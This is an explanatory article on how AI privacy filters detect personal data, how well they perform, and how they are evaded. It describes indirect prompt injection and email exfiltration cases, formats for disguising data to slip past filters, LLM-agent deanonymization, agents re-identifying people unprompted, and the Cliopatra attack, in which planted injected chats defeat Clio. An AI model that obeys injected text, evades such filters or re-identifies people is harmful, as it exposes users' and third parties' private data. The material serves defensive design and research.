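# How AI content filters protect personal data, how they are attacked, and how to design them securely

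## What are AI content filters, and where do they meet personal data?

An AI content filter, or guardrail, is a program or model, separate from an AI system's main model, that inspects the main model's input or output and passes, blocks or alters it. Many filters look for violence, hate speech or requests for help with a crime. Others look for information about people. Such a filter may stop a clerk from sending a customer's card number to a chatbot, or remove a phone number from a reply before anyone reads it. Removing such information or replacing it with a placeholder is called redaction. The simplest filters match text against a list of patterns. Others use a guard model, which is a language model or classifier that judges whether text breaks a policy.

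Whatever the design, few outcomes are possible. Morpht's *Protecting PII in Drupal AI* (2026), a web agency's guide to filters for the Drupal website software, lists four: the filter lets the text pass, stops the exchange, rewrites the input or rewrites the output. (PII stands for personally identifiable information.)

Filters now have to handle more personal data than they did when chatbots worked only from their training and what the user typed. Microsoft says its Copilot assistant draws on a user's emails, files, chats and meetings, the public web, and anything the user attaches.

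### One request through an office assistant

For example, Ruth, who works in a personnel department, uses an office assistant of this type that can read her mail and files, search the web, and display links and images. She asks it to summarise what her colleague Paul has written about his return from sick leave, and to find physiotherapists near his home. Paul has never used the assistant.

Microsoft documents how Microsoft 365 Copilot handles such a request. Copilot receives the prompt, which is the text of the request, and adds relevant material from mail and documents that the user has permission to open. It then sends the expanded prompt to a large language model. Before returning the answer, it runs what Microsoft calls responsible AI checks and security, compliance and privacy reviews. If Ruth's assistant works the same way, its operator can place filters at six points.

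The earliest point where a filter can act is the user's input. A filter there checks Ruth's request before the model receives it, and can redact Paul's name or block a request that breaks the employer's rules. It misses most of the personal data in this case, because Paul's medical details are in his emails, not in what Ruth typed.

Those emails enter at the next point, with the retrieved documents. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agents (AI systems that act by using software tools), treats retrieved results and stored memory as inputs that need checking, along with the user's own words. It also describes lists of approved web addresses that limit where an agent may fetch data. A filter on retrieved documents can redact Paul's phone number and look for text that someone has planted to manipulate the model. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks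 with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes classifiers that check emails and files for malicious instructions and keep the offending content out of what the Gemini assistant uses.

To find a physiotherapist, the model must call a tool, meaning a function outside itself such as a search engine or a mail program. It writes the search query, which may contain Paul's street and the nature of his injury. A filter on tool calls inspects the tool's name and the text being sent to it. Operators can easily leave tool calls unfiltered. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, warns that the PII filter in its Bedrock service does not evaluate PII that the model writes into tool call arguments. Microsoft's Foundry service lets customers set controls separately for user input, tool calls, tool responses and output. Its documentation gives the example of an agent whose control for violent content is set only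 on input and output, so the service scans neither the tool call nor the tool's response. Customers set the PII control in the same way, so Paul's address could also go unscanned in a tool call.

The next place to filter is the model's output, the summary Ruth is about to read. A filter can redact a home address here even if every earlier check missed it.

Before the summary appears on her screen, the application turns the model's text into a page with working links and images. To display an image, the application may have to request a file from a third-party server. Google's Gemini does not render external images, and it replaces suspicious links with a notice. Google credits the image rule with making Gemini immune to EchoLeak, an attack that extracted data through image loading.

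Finally, a filter can inspect outgoing network requests. A web address can carry data, and anyone who controls the receiving server can read the full address in its logs. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that a list of trusted sites is weak protection because a trusted site may redirect the request elsewhere. OpenAI's software instead checks whether the exact address is in an index of public web pages, which a crawler compiles without access to anyone's conversations. An address that was public before the conversation is unlikely to contain that user's secrets, so the agent may fetch it automatically. If the address is not in the index, the agent looks for another source or the user gets a warning. The check covers leaks through the address itself and gives no assurance about the page's content.

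The Agent Control Specification, which Microsoft released in 2026, uses a finer division, with eight interception points that include the agent's startup and shutdown. In arguing for it, Microsoft identifies a weakness that adding checkpoints alone does not fix. Classifiers often receive isolated text, without information about which tool is about to run or what the agent has already read. A credential that is safe for posting a meeting summary becomes dangerous once the agent has opened a confidential document. Likewise, a search for physiotherapists on a given street reveals little by itself, but much more if the search company can link it to Paul.

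### Filters, refusals and instructions

A model may also decline a request itself because its developer trained it to, which is called a refusal. *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?*, a study by Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, distinguishes this training from filters. Training shapes what the model tends to do, while filters sit outside the model, where an operator can add or update them without changing it.

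It can be hard to tell a filter's redaction from a model's own refusal by looking at the output. Strathweb's *PII guardrails for .NET applications* (2026), a programmer's walkthrough, shows both in a single reply. A tool returned a customer record with an email address, a phone number and a US social security number, and a filter replaced all three with placeholders before the model received the record. The model then summarised the contact details, placeholders included, and added that it could not share social security numbers, although it had never received the number. Someone reading only the reply might think the model's refusal had protected the number, when the filter had already removed it.

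The same ambiguity affects measurements. Unit 42 sent 123 attack prompts to three commercial platforms with the input filters off and the output filters on. The output filters blocked two replies on one platform, one on another and none on the third. These counts are low partly because the model had often refused, so its reply contained nothing to block, but the filters also missed some harmful replies.

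Operators often also give the model written instructions, such as not to repeat personal information, but these are not filters. Morpht calls such an instruction "a suggestion, not a control". Microsoft points out that the model receives it in the same stream of text as the user's words, the retrieved documents and anything an attacker has inserted.

### Personal data and PII

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data, in *Chapter I General provisions*, as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". A person is identifiable if someone can single them out, directly or indirectly, by a name, number, location or online identifier, or by facts about their body, mind, finances, culture or social position. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, in *What is personal data?*, calls this a broad concept and acknowledges that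 it is sometimes unclear whether information qualifies. The definition looks likely to last, because member states have agreed to keep it in their negotiating position on a reform of the EU's digital laws, as White reported in October 2026 in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

PII is an American term, and official American definitions can be almost as wide. One definition in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, covers medical, educational, financial and employment information that someone could link to an individual. Filter makers work with a narrower range of items, those that their detectors can find. AWS offers built-in PII types, and customers can add their own patterns. Morpht's set for Australian government websites covers email addresses, phone numbers, tax file numbers, Medicare numbers, payment cards, passports and driving licences.

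The difference matters in Ruth's summary. One of Paul's emails might read, "The night shift's only forklift driver will be back on Monday, three weeks after his knee operation." It contains no name and no number, so a detector that works from a list of types has nothing to redact. But every colleague would know who it was about, so the sentence is personal data, and the mention of his operation makes it health data too.

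### Where the data lies

Some personal data is in the text the model was trained on. If that text included someone's phone number, the model may reproduce it, and Unit 42 lists this among the cases output filters are meant to catch. In an office assistant, much more of the personal data is in connected files. Copilot opens only what the signed-in user could already open, so Ruth can't use it to read the finance director's mail. But permission to read a document, such as Ruth's permission to read Paul's emails, doesn't determine where its contents may go next.

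The conversation with the assistant is another place where personal data is stored. Microsoft keeps the user's prompt and Copilot's response, including its citations, as an interaction history. So once the assistant has summarised Paul's medical news, a copy exists outside his emails. Morpht notes that if the model runs on another company's servers, the prompt may also cross borders, and the provider may log it or keep it for abuse monitoring.

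A filter can also create records of its own. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, stated in 2024 that if its safety classifiers flagged prompts and outputs from its consumer services, it would keep them for up to two years and the classifiers' scores for seven. Prowler, a cloud security company, found that when Bedrock's filter blocks a message or masks PII, the original text can remain in the logs in plain form. Anyone with access to those logs could then read a card number that never reached the model. Prowler sells checks for this sort of mistake and so has an interest in the finding, but its example log shows the problem directly.

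### Attackers and harms

One type of attacker is a user who tries to get personal data out of the system by typing requests. The data might be a phone number from the training data or a file that the operator connected by mistake. The attacker sees the replies and can rephrase the request and try again.

Another is an outsider with no account, who plants text where the assistant will read it. The method is prompt injection, in which a model treats text from an untrusted source as an instruction. It works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it is reading as one run of text, with no dependable boundary between them. An email to Ruth might contain a line, invisible on her screen, that instructs any assistant reading the message to collect other emails and send them to a web address. Google calls this an indirect prompt injection, to distinguish it from commands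 that an attacker types directly into the prompt. Ruth need not do anything unusual. In *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026), who works on Google's AI security team, warns that some attacks may need no input from the user at all, and that the problem cannot be solved once and then set aside.

Such attacks work on real products. In January 2026 the programmer Simon Willison described one against Superhuman AI, a mail assistant. When the user asked for a summary of recent mail, a planted message caused the assistant to submit the contents of dozens of other emails, some with financial, legal and medical information, to a form that the attacker controlled. Moving data out of a system to a place the attacker can read is called exfiltration. Superhuman has since issued a fix.

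An attacker may instead go after the filter's supplier or its records. A filter has to read text before redacting it, so whoever controls the filter can read it too. On 11 May 2026, someone published a malicious version of guardrails-ai, a software package for building filters, on the public repository that Python programmers install from. It stole credentials and used them to spread to other packages, according to OSV's *MAL-2026-3607* (2026), an entry in an open database of software vulnerabilities. Security researchers identified it within about two hours. In OSV's *GHSA-xmpw-2vmm-p4p6* (2026), the package's maintainers reported no evidence that user data had left through their own systems, but they advised anyone who had installed the package to treat the computer as potentially compromised.

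These attackers can cause two harms, exposure and misuse. Exposure means personal data leaves the system and reaches someone who should not have it, as in the Superhuman case. Misuse means someone uses the system against a person. For example, Ruth could ask the assistant to work out from public web pages where Paul spends his evenings, without any confidential file leaving the company. The distinction is older than language models. *Guide to Protecting the Confidentiality of Personally Identifiable Information* (McCallister, Grance and Scarfone, 2010) calls for protection against inappropriate use as well as inappropriate access and disclosure. Redaction mainly protects against exposure. To stop misuse, a filter has to judge the purpose of a request, which may not be clear from the wording.

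### Counting a filter's errors

A filter can let through content it should catch or block content it should allow. Unit 42 measured both errors in early 2025, with every filter on its strictest setting. It sent each platform the 123 attack prompts and 1,000 harmless ones. The input filters performed as follows.

| Platform | Attacks blocked | Attacks missed | Harmless prompts blocked | Harmless prompts passed |
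|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 | 58 | 1 | 999 |
| 2 | 112 | 11 | 6 | 994 |
| 3 | 114 | 9 | 131 | 869 |

Recall is the share of the items a filter should catch that it does catch. Platform 3's recall was 93% (114 of 123), and Platform 1's was 53%. A false positive is harmless content that a filter blocks or redacts. Platform 3 produced 131 false positives, 95 of which were mathematics questions. Precision is the share of blocked items that the filter should have blocked. Platform 3's precision was 47% (114 of 245), compared with 95% for Platform 2. Platform 3 caught two more attacks than Platform 2 but produced 125 more false positives.

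Precision also depends on how common attacks are. Attacks made up about a ninth of Unit 42's prompts, far more than most offices would expect. If an office sent 100,000 prompts and 100 were attacks, Platform 3 would stop about 93 attacks and some 13,000 harmless requests at the measured rates, so its precision would fall below 1%. Platform 2 would stop 91 attacks and about 600 harmless requests. An operator facing 13,000 complaints is likely to loosen the filter, which lowers its recall.

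Evaluations of redaction filters usually count items of PII rather than whole prompts. A filter that finds 95 of the 100 phone numbers in Ruth's mailbox has a recall of 95%, and the other five numbers reach the model.

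## How do filters recognise personal data, and what do they miss?

A redaction filter can replace only the text that its detector marks. Most detectors use one or more of four designs: patterns, models that recognise names, classifiers that label every word with a type of PII, and general language models asked to list the PII in a passage. Whether a word is personal data can depend on context. *PRvL* (Garza, Kotal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "Jordan", which may be a person's name or a country.

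### Patterns and checksums

Pattern detectors search for text of a fixed shape. A programmer describes the shape in a formula called a regular expression, such as one for "three digits, a hyphen, two digits, a hyphen, four digits" to match a US social security number. Pdftools' *Pattern recognizers*, the documentation of a commercial redaction product, describes software that runs each expression against the text. The software can then reject matches with an invalid format and test a checksum. It raises the confidence score if certain words appear near the match.

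A checksum is a calculation on a number's digits that lets software detect typing errors. For payment cards, the software starts from the right, doubles every second digit, subtracts nine from any result above nine, and adds everything up. The total for a valid card number is a multiple of ten. Only about one in ten random strings of digits passes, so the test removes most order numbers that happen to be as long as a card number. But if a customer mistypes one digit of a card number, the test fails, and a filter that rejects failed matches lets the other digits through. Pdftools lets operators lower the score of such a match instead of rejecting it.

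Patterns are fast and easy to audit, but they find only what someone has described in advance, and each country needs its own. Presidio, Microsoft's widely used open-source detection framework, has many of them. Microsoft's *Supported entities* lists South Korea's 13-digit resident registration number, for example, which Presidio detects with a pattern, nearby words and custom logic. Microsoft says each Presidio recogniser can use rules, machine learning or both.

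### Named-entity recognition

Names have no fixed format, so Presidio by default finds them through named-entity recognition (NER), using the open-source language-processing library spaCy. The software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model uses each token and its neighbours to estimate whether the token belongs to a person's name, a place, an organisation or none of these. The software then joins neighbouring tokens of the same type into one name. The model was trained on text in which names were already marked, so it can recognise a name that is on no list. It works best on names that resemble those in its training text, with capital letters and familiar parts.

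### Token classifiers

OpenAI's Privacy Filter, released in April 2026, also labels tokens, but OpenAI trained it specifically on PII. It is free to download and small enough to run on a laptop, so text need not leave the user's machine. OpenAI uses a further-trained version in its own work. *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (De Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) lists eight labels: names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. No label covers health or occupation, so the filter would leave the news of Paul's knee operation in the text. Operators can add a label only by training the model further.

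Each label has four versions, which show whether a token begins an item, lies inside it, ends it or makes up the whole item. In "Ben Morgan", the first word should get the tag "begin name" and the second "end name". There is one more tag for ordinary text, so the model produces 33 scores for every token, one for each tag.

Choosing the highest-scoring label for each token separately can produce an impossible sequence. Suppose the model gives "Ben" a probability of 0.60 for "begin name", 0.30 for "whole name" and 0.10 for ordinary text. It gives "Morgan" 0.50 for ordinary text, 0.45 for "end name" and 0.05 for "whole name". "Ben" is then labelled as the beginning of a name and "Morgan" as ordinary text, so the name has no end. UC San Diego warns users of the model about such inconsistent boundaries.

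Privacy Filter therefore uses constrained Viterbi decoding, which compares whole sequences of tags and allows only legal ones. In the example, "begin name, end name" scores 0.60 × 0.45 = 0.27. The best alternative, "whole name, ordinary text", scores 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.15, so the filter redacts both words. As the Viterbi algorithm moves through the text, it keeps only the best sequence so far ending in each possible tag, so it doesn't have to list every possible sequence.

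The real decoder also adds a score for each step from one tag to the next, and operators can adjust six of these scores. If operators make it easier to start and continue an item, the filter catches more PII but also redacts more harmless text. The opposite setting favours precision. OpenAI calls each setting an operating point.

### Language models as extractors

An operator can also ask a general language model to list all the PII in a passage or replace it with placeholders. Garza and colleagues describe adapting a model for this by training it either on pairs of original and redacted text or to follow a written instruction with a few examples. The model can draw on its wide knowledge of misspellings, slang and other languages.

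However, the model generates its answer as text, so it may omit an item, label it with the wrong type, or break the required format, which leaves the software unable to read the answer. Like a guard model, it is also vulnerable to prompt injection.

### Tidy résumés and messy messages

*Redacting Personal Data* (Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compared four filters on 100 synthetic résumés. The researchers work for the Indian arm of ManpowerGroup, a recruitment company. Each résumé contained nine values to redact: the applicant's first name, last name, email address, phone number, street address, postcode and date of birth, and the name and phone number of one reference. All four filters received the applicant's name in advance and searched for it.

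The filter that otherwise used only patterns caught 800 of the 900 values, missing only the names of the 100 references. The other three filters added a name model, either through Presidio or by using spaCy directly, and caught all 900. The fastest of these took 13.5 milliseconds per résumé, compared with 0.2 milliseconds for patterns alone. A typical call to a large language model took about nine seconds, so the added delay is a poor reason to leave out the name model.

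The design of the test largely fixed both results. Eight of the nine values in each résumé matched a pattern or the name supplied in advance, so a filter that checked only for these would catch eight ninths. With four references per résumé instead of one, the same filter would have caught 11 of 15 values, or 73%. The perfect scores come from résumés with a single layout and only five different reference names. Yashwant and colleagues expect all four designs to miss some PII in real text.

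In Ruth's office, Paul is in the same position as the reference. The assistant has Ruth's name because she signed in, but it has no list of everyone her mail might mention.

In *Mind the Gap*, Zafar and Nowaczyk (2026) tested how well detectors find PII in less tidy text. They generated 100 well-punctuated examples and 560 messy ones. The messy set contained 2,330 items of PII and covered seven kinds of text: run-on sentences, casual conversation, abbreviations, typing errors, mixed languages, several types of PII packed together, and ambiguous words such as "Amazon" and "Alexa". They tested spaCy, Presidio and Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model which they asked to extract PII. The table gives recall on tidy text, then on messy text. The study scored spaCy only on names and locations.

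| Type of PII | spaCy | Presidio | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 96.7% → 95.1% | 96.7% → 95.1% | 73.3% → 77.7% |
| Locations | 72.5% → 45.7% | 72.5% → 45.7% | 93.8% → 47.1% |
| Email addresses | – | 100% → 95.2% | 100% → 93.8% |
| Phone numbers | – | 80.0% → 76.3% | 100% → 100% |
| Payment cards | – | 90.0% → 70.0% | 100% → 54.3% |
| US social security numbers | – | 100% → 100% | 100% → 92.2% |

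Recall for locations fell below half for all three detectors, though the causes differed. SpaCy failed to recognise unfamiliar town names and labelled some, such as "East David", as people. The software that generated the data invented many of the towns, such as "Kellieborough", so recall may be higher for well-known places. Presidio has the same figures as spaCy for names and locations because it uses spaCy to detect both.

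Qwen often included the town in a longer address instead of listing it separately. The study counted this as a missed location, but a filter that redacted the whole address would have hidden the town. Qwen also labelled many card numbers as social security numbers, but a filter that redacted both would still have hidden them.

Other failures would have exposed PII. Presidio missed email addresses with "at" and "dot" written as words, phone numbers with extensions and card numbers with unusual spacing. Qwen missed 22% of the names in the messy set. It returned an empty list for some chatty messages, and 14 of its answers were too malformed for the software to extract anything. The scoring also gave a detector full credit for marking any part of an item, so half an address could remain visible and still count as caught.

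Zafar and Nowaczyk recommend running the different designs together, because an item then gets through only if all of them miss it. The benefit depends on whether the detectors have different weaknesses. For example, adding spaCy to Presidio would do little to improve the detection of names, since Presidio already contains it.

### When the clue is missing

Privacy Filter had a token-level recall of 98% on PII-Masking-300k, a large synthetic benchmark. De Bourcy and colleagues also tested how much the filter relies on surrounding words. They put a clue such as "this is my home landline number" before or after the personal data, or left the clue out. Each version had about 1,200 short English examples.

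| Type of PII | Clue before | Clue after | No clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 86.3% | 70.5% | 58.4% |
| Names | 99.4% | 95.5% | 88.5% |
| Email addresses | 100% | 97.4% | 96.2% |
| Phone numbers | 91.9% | 57.4% | 31.8% |
| Dates | 89.4% | 49.6% | 22.0% |
| Addresses | 41.4% | 36.8% | 21.4% |

An email address is recognisable anywhere, but a bare row of digits may be a phone number or a part number, and even a person could not always tell which. Bare values are common in practice. A spreadsheet may have the word "phone" only at the top of a column, and in a chat, one message may ask for a number and the next contain only the number. A filter that scans each message separately cannot use the request as a clue. Missing clues do not explain the result for addresses, since the filter caught only 41% of them even with a clue in front.

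In another test, recall fell as the distance grew between an account number and the clue identifying it. The text introduced a code word, such as "marigold", to stand for an account number, and gave the number much later. De Bourcy and colleagues suggest that the training data contained too few examples of this kind. The model's structure also limits how far away a clue can be. In each of its eight layers, a token can draw on at most 128 tokens to either side, so a clue more than 1,024 tokens away cannot affect the result, even though the filter accepts documents of up to 128,000 tokens.

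Recall also varied by language, from 93% for Portuguese to 80% for Hausa in a test of 13 languages outside the main benchmark.

*OpenAI Privacy Filter* (2026), an independent evaluation, tested OpenAI's Privacy Filter on data from 32 sources. It reported F1, which combines precision and recall into a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if both are high. Privacy Filter scored 0.855 on AI4Privacy's synthetic text but 0.596 on customer-support text. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, did better than Privacy Filter on medical, legal and financial text.

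Low scores can partly reflect disagreement about what counts as PII. One dataset of medical and legal questions labels only the writer's own details, so a filter that also redacts a relative's name loses precision. Privacy Filter had 41% precision and 80% recall on this dataset. After de Bourcy and colleagues trained it on a tenth of the dataset's training examples, both rose to 96%.

### From missed items to leaking documents

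A filter with 98% recall can still leak data from many documents, because a document often contains many items. If the filter catches each value independently with probability 0.98, a document with nine values, like the résumés, has a 0.98⁹, or about 83%, chance of leaking nothing. About 17% of such documents therefore leak at least one value, and in a batch of 20, the chance that at least one document leaks is 97%. To keep the chance of a leak from a single document below 1%, the filter would need a recall of about 99.9%.

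Real misses are not independent, because one badly formatted document may cause several. The average is still 9 × 0.02 = 0.18 misses per document, but the share of documents that leak can range from 2%, if misses always come nine at a time and expose every value in a document, to 18%, if each miss falls in a different document. In the résumé test, the patterns-only filter's misses were spread as widely as possible, so it caught 88.9% of the values but leaked a name from every résumé.

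### When an attacker chooses the format

These averages come from text that was not written to evade a filter. A language model will usually write a phone number in whatever style the user requests, and an output filter has to recognise that style. Someone sending data out through an input filter can disguise it the same way. Because an attacker can choose the format the filter handles worst, average recall is a poor guide to how well the filter stops attacks.

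De Bourcy and colleagues measured Privacy Filter on ten kinds of disguised or awkward PII.

| Change to the text | Examples | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual spacing | 270 | 63.1% | 69.9% |
| Digits written as words | 156 | 67.4% | 71.5% |
| Misleading description | 178 | 68.7% | 72.8% |
| Phonetic alphabet | 115 | 69.4% | 27.3% |
| Line breaks inside the item | 219 | 81.2% | 45.3% |
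| Look-alike characters | 247 | 90.7% | 82.4% |
| Emoji in place of a symbol | 31 | 93.5% | 90.6% |
| Very short names | 24 | 95.8% | 88.5% |
| Emoji in place of a word | 46 | 96.2% | 94.9% |
| "At" and "dot" written out | 85 | 97.6% | 56.1% |

A misleading description might present an account number as a series of dice rolls. Privacy Filter detected written-out email addresses with little trouble, although Presidio's pattern missed them.

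Against a filter with 98% recall, an attacker who wants one value succeeds about 2% of the time. Unusual spacing raises that to about 37%. An attacker who can try unusual spacing, spelled-out digits and the phonetic alphabet in turn would succeed at least once about 70% of the time if the misses were independent. The misses probably overlap, which would lower that figure. But the tests mostly changed one thing at a time and did not search for the worst case, so an attacker might also succeed more often. Because Privacy Filter is free to download, an attacker can run such a search privately and send the operator only the version that works.

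One defence is to undo the disguise before looking for PII. *PerceptFence* (2026) describes a filter for assistants that can see a user's screen. The filter converts look-alike characters to ordinary ones and removes separators between digits. This worked on both disguised items in the test, but two items are too few to estimate a success rate. The method also doesn't address rewording. *BodhiPromptShield* (2026), a study of filters for agents, found that rewording defeated detectors that had withstood typographic changes.

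Another defence is to write more patterns. *CTIGuardian* (Batan Arachchige, Vatsalan and colleagues, 2025) tested this on reports about cyberattacks, which often replace the dots in email and internet addresses with brackets or words. Presidio still missed some of these altered addresses after it was given extra patterns for the common forms. GPT-4o mini, a language model, was given a few examples of the same forms and also removed variants that the examples did not cover.

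The evidence for this difference is one sample passage. The study's larger comparison counted only exact copies of the original items left in the text, so it would have missed a disguised address. The language model was also slow, taking 1.2 seconds per redaction, and instead of inserting placeholders it rewrote sentences, which can change their meaning.

### Personal data in reasoning traces

Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and some services display or store this reasoning. A filter that checks only the final answer misses any PII in those steps. Ahrend, Eder and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Reasoning Traces*, put fictional PII of 11 types into prompts and asked six models to retrieve it, 100 times for each type. On average, the PII appeared in 52% of responses when they asked directly and in 86% when they asked the model to reason step by step.

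They then tested five filters that judged whether each step-by-step response contained a given type of PII. Across the six models, 584 responses repeated the person's name. A pattern-matching filter caught none of them because it had no pattern for names. It also missed about half the phone numbers because its pattern required a plus sign. A simple classifier based on word frequencies caught five names, all from two of the six models. OpenAI's o4-mini, asked to judge the responses, caught 151, or 26%.

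GLiNER2, an NER model that accepts a list of types to look for, flagged all 584. That is perfect recall, but a filter that flags everything would also achieve it. For OpenAI's o3, 16 responses did not repeat the name, and the published F1 score implies that GLiNER2 flagged those too. For DeepSeek-R1, it flagged the 50 responses that contained a social security number and also the 50 that did not. The paper's summary gives GLiNER2 an average recall of 56%, which conflicts with its detailed counts, where the average is above 90% for every model.

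A filter that works on one model's output may fail on another's. Claude Opus, used as a judge, caught all 100 social security numbers in Llama 3.3's responses but none of the 50 in DeepSeek-R1's. Ahrend and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek-R1's long reasoning puts PII into altered contexts that are harder to recognise. But they counted a leak only when the complete item reappeared, so the numbers the judge missed were present in full. An operator who replaces the main model therefore needs to test the filter again.

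## Why can people still be identified after redaction?

A filter that caught every item on its list would still leave some people identifiable. If it removed all the names, numbers and addresses from Paul's emails, the line about the night shift's only forklift driver would still identify him. Re-identification means linking a text or record to a person after its identifiers have been removed. It usually combines several ordinary details that reveal little on their own.

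### How ordinary details single someone out

Suppose a company publishes chats from its assistant after removing every identifier. In the chats, one user mentions working nights in a warehouse, raising twins and growing up abroad. A reader knows that this user lives in a town with 40,000 adults. If one adult in 40 works nights in a warehouse, 1,000 people fit. If one in 50 of those is raising twins, 20 people fit, and if one in eight of those grew up abroad, two or three do. A fourth detail, such as a knee operation in March, would probably leave only one person.

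This calculation assumes that the details are unrelated. Working nights and sleeping until mid-afternoon describe much the same people, so the second adds little to the first. But a few unrelated details can be enough to identify most people. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites Latanya Sweeney's finding that ZIP code, birth date and gender together single out 87% of the US population. A rough calculation shows why. Over 80 years there are about 58,000 combinations of gender and birth date (2 × 365 × 80). In a ZIP code with 8,000 residents whose birth dates are spread evenly across those years, each resident has an 87% chance of having a unique combination. The exact match with Sweeney's figure is a coincidence, since ZIP codes vary widely in size.

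To name the only person who matches the details left after redaction, an attacker needs an outside record that contains the same details and a name, such as a staff page or a social media profile. For example, after Netflix released film ratings without names, Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov matched some of the raters to public profiles on the film website IMDb, using only a handful of film preferences.

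Writing style can also identify someone. If a person never capitalises sentences, their text will still show that habit after a filter replaces their name. Stylometry compares such habits, including sentence structure and the use of common words such as "of" and "but". There is less evidence that style alone can identify someone in a large group, because a long-running series of stylometry tests uses collections of only about 100 authors.

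### Language models as investigators

Attribute inference means working out a fact about someone that the text does not state. A remark about catching the ferry to work, for instance, narrows down where the writer lives. In 2024, Robin Staab and colleagues showed that language models could infer people's location, occupation and income from their online posts with high accuracy. A skilled investigator could often draw the same conclusions, but a model does it far more cheaply.

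Lermen and colleagues went on to automate the search for a person's name. They selected 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. They summarised each user's posts and removed names, account handles and other direct identifiers, then gave the result to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent correctly named 226 users (67%) and named the wrong person for 25. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars.

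A second experiment tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to their owners' accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News, again with identifiers removed. A language model first summarised each account's posts into a profile. Software then converted the profiles into embeddings, lists of numbers that are close together when texts have similar meanings. It used these to find the 100 accounts closest to each LinkedIn profile. One model picked the most likely match, and a stronger model checked the choice and gave it a confidence score. The attacker could discard matches below a chosen score.

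With the threshold set so that 99% of the reported matches were correct, the method found 45.1% of the people. Embeddings alone found 4.4%, and an adapted version of the Netflix attack found 0.1%. Every person in this test had an account to find, which makes high precision easier to reach. In general, precision depends on π, the share of people sought who have an account in the pool:

Precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + π × FMR + (1 − π) × FPIR)

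TPR is the share of people with an account whom the attack matches correctly, and FMR is the share whom it matches to the wrong account. FPIR is the share of people without an account for whom the attack still reports a match. If everyone has an account, an attack with a TPR of 45% and an FMR and FPIR of 0.5% each has a precision of 99%, meaning that 99% of the matches it reports are correct. If only one person in 100 has an account, precision falls to 47%. An attacker can respond by raising the threshold for reporting a match. In a separate test on Reddit accounts, Lermen and colleagues calculated that the attack could keep 90% precision and still find about 9% of the people who had a match, even if only one person in 10,000 had one.

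People are easier to identify the more they write. When Lermen and colleagues split each Reddit user's film discussions into two artificial accounts and tried to match the halves, they succeeded for 3.1% of users who had mentioned one film in both halves and 48.1% of those with ten or more in common, at 90% precision. The people in these tests may be easier to identify than most. Each Reddit user's two halves came from the same website, and the Hacker News users had chosen to reveal who they were. Someone hiding their identity would probably write more carefully.

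Agents can also re-identify people without being asked to. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found that agents sometimes linked records to individuals during harmless analytical tasks, and did so more often when asked. On the Netflix data, with the fewest clues, agents recovered 79.2% of identities, compared with 56.0% for a classical matching method.

In the newest study, *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) generated 822 interviews about using AI at work, each based on public information about a real person who had taken part in a Reddit question-and-answer session. They removed direct identifiers, then tested whether 15 combinations of models and settings could identify the people. The five best each identified between 47.0% and 48.3%, with at most ten web searches per interview. Three models with freely downloadable weights identified 15% to 28% without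 searching, using only what they had learned in training, so turning off web access removes only part of the risk.

All these people had put a lot about themselves online. Wen and Li also examined 1,250 real interviews that Anthropic had published with identifiers removed, and verified 43 matches, or 3.4%. That figure may be closer to the risk for an ordinary participant, although nobody outside Anthropic has the real names needed to check it.

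### Clio, a language model used as a privacy filter

If details identify people, a filter could publish only what many people have in common. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system of the same name that Anthropic built to study how people use Claude without staff reading their chats. A language model summarises each chat and is told to omit private information. Software groups similar summaries and drops any group with too few chats or too few accounts. A second model, also told to omit private information, describes each remaining group, and a third model checks the descriptions. Analysts see only the descriptions that pass.

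Clio's definition of private information is much wider than a PII detector's list, covering anything that could identify a small group, such as a village of 100 people. Tamkin and colleagues audited 5,000 conversations and found no private information in the final descriptions. Clio remained useful, assigning 94% of synthetic chats to the right broad topic. But its protection depends on models following instructions and on attackers not interfering with the data. Tamkin and colleagues offered no mathematical guarantee, because one is hard to apply to free-text descriptions.

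### How planted chats defeated the grouping

*Cliopatra* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) describes an attack on a local copy of Clio. The attacker wants to know which disease a particular person has discussed with the assistant. The attacker knows the person's age, gender and one symptom, as well as which models the system uses and the minimum group size. The attacker also has a list of 47 possible diseases and can read the published descriptions.

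Suppose the minimum group size is 50, and the attacker plants 49 chats that resemble what the target probably wrote. Clio would drop a group of 49, but if the target's chat joins it, the group reaches 50 and Clio describes it. The minimum is supposed to hide each person among many others, but here the attacker wrote all the other chats. The planted chats also contain prompt injections, which get the text past the summary step and induce the next model to include the target's disease in the description.

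Annamalai and colleagues mixed synthetic medical chats with 1,000 real chats from a public collection and ran the attack on 100 targets, using four families of models. The table's last column counts only the cases where the attacker found a matching description that named a disease. The column before it also includes the cases where the attacker found no such description and guessed.

| Models running Clio | Disease still in the summary | Target grouped with planted chats | Disease correct, guessing if necessary | Attacker sure of the answer |
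|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 73% | 89% | 71% | 65% |
| Gemma | 39% | 46% | 37% | 19% |
| Llama | 51% | 52% | 37% | 20% |
| Claude | 49% | 43% | 34% | 17% |

Guessing from the age, gender and symptom alone was right 22% of the time, so the 34% for Claude is a modest improvement. The last column matters more. When the attacker was sure, the answer was always right for three of the model families and right 98% of the time for Qwen. The paper's headline figure of 65% comes from Qwen, and nobody had tuned Clio's instructions for that model. With Claude, the attacker got a reliable answer for 17 of every 100 people.

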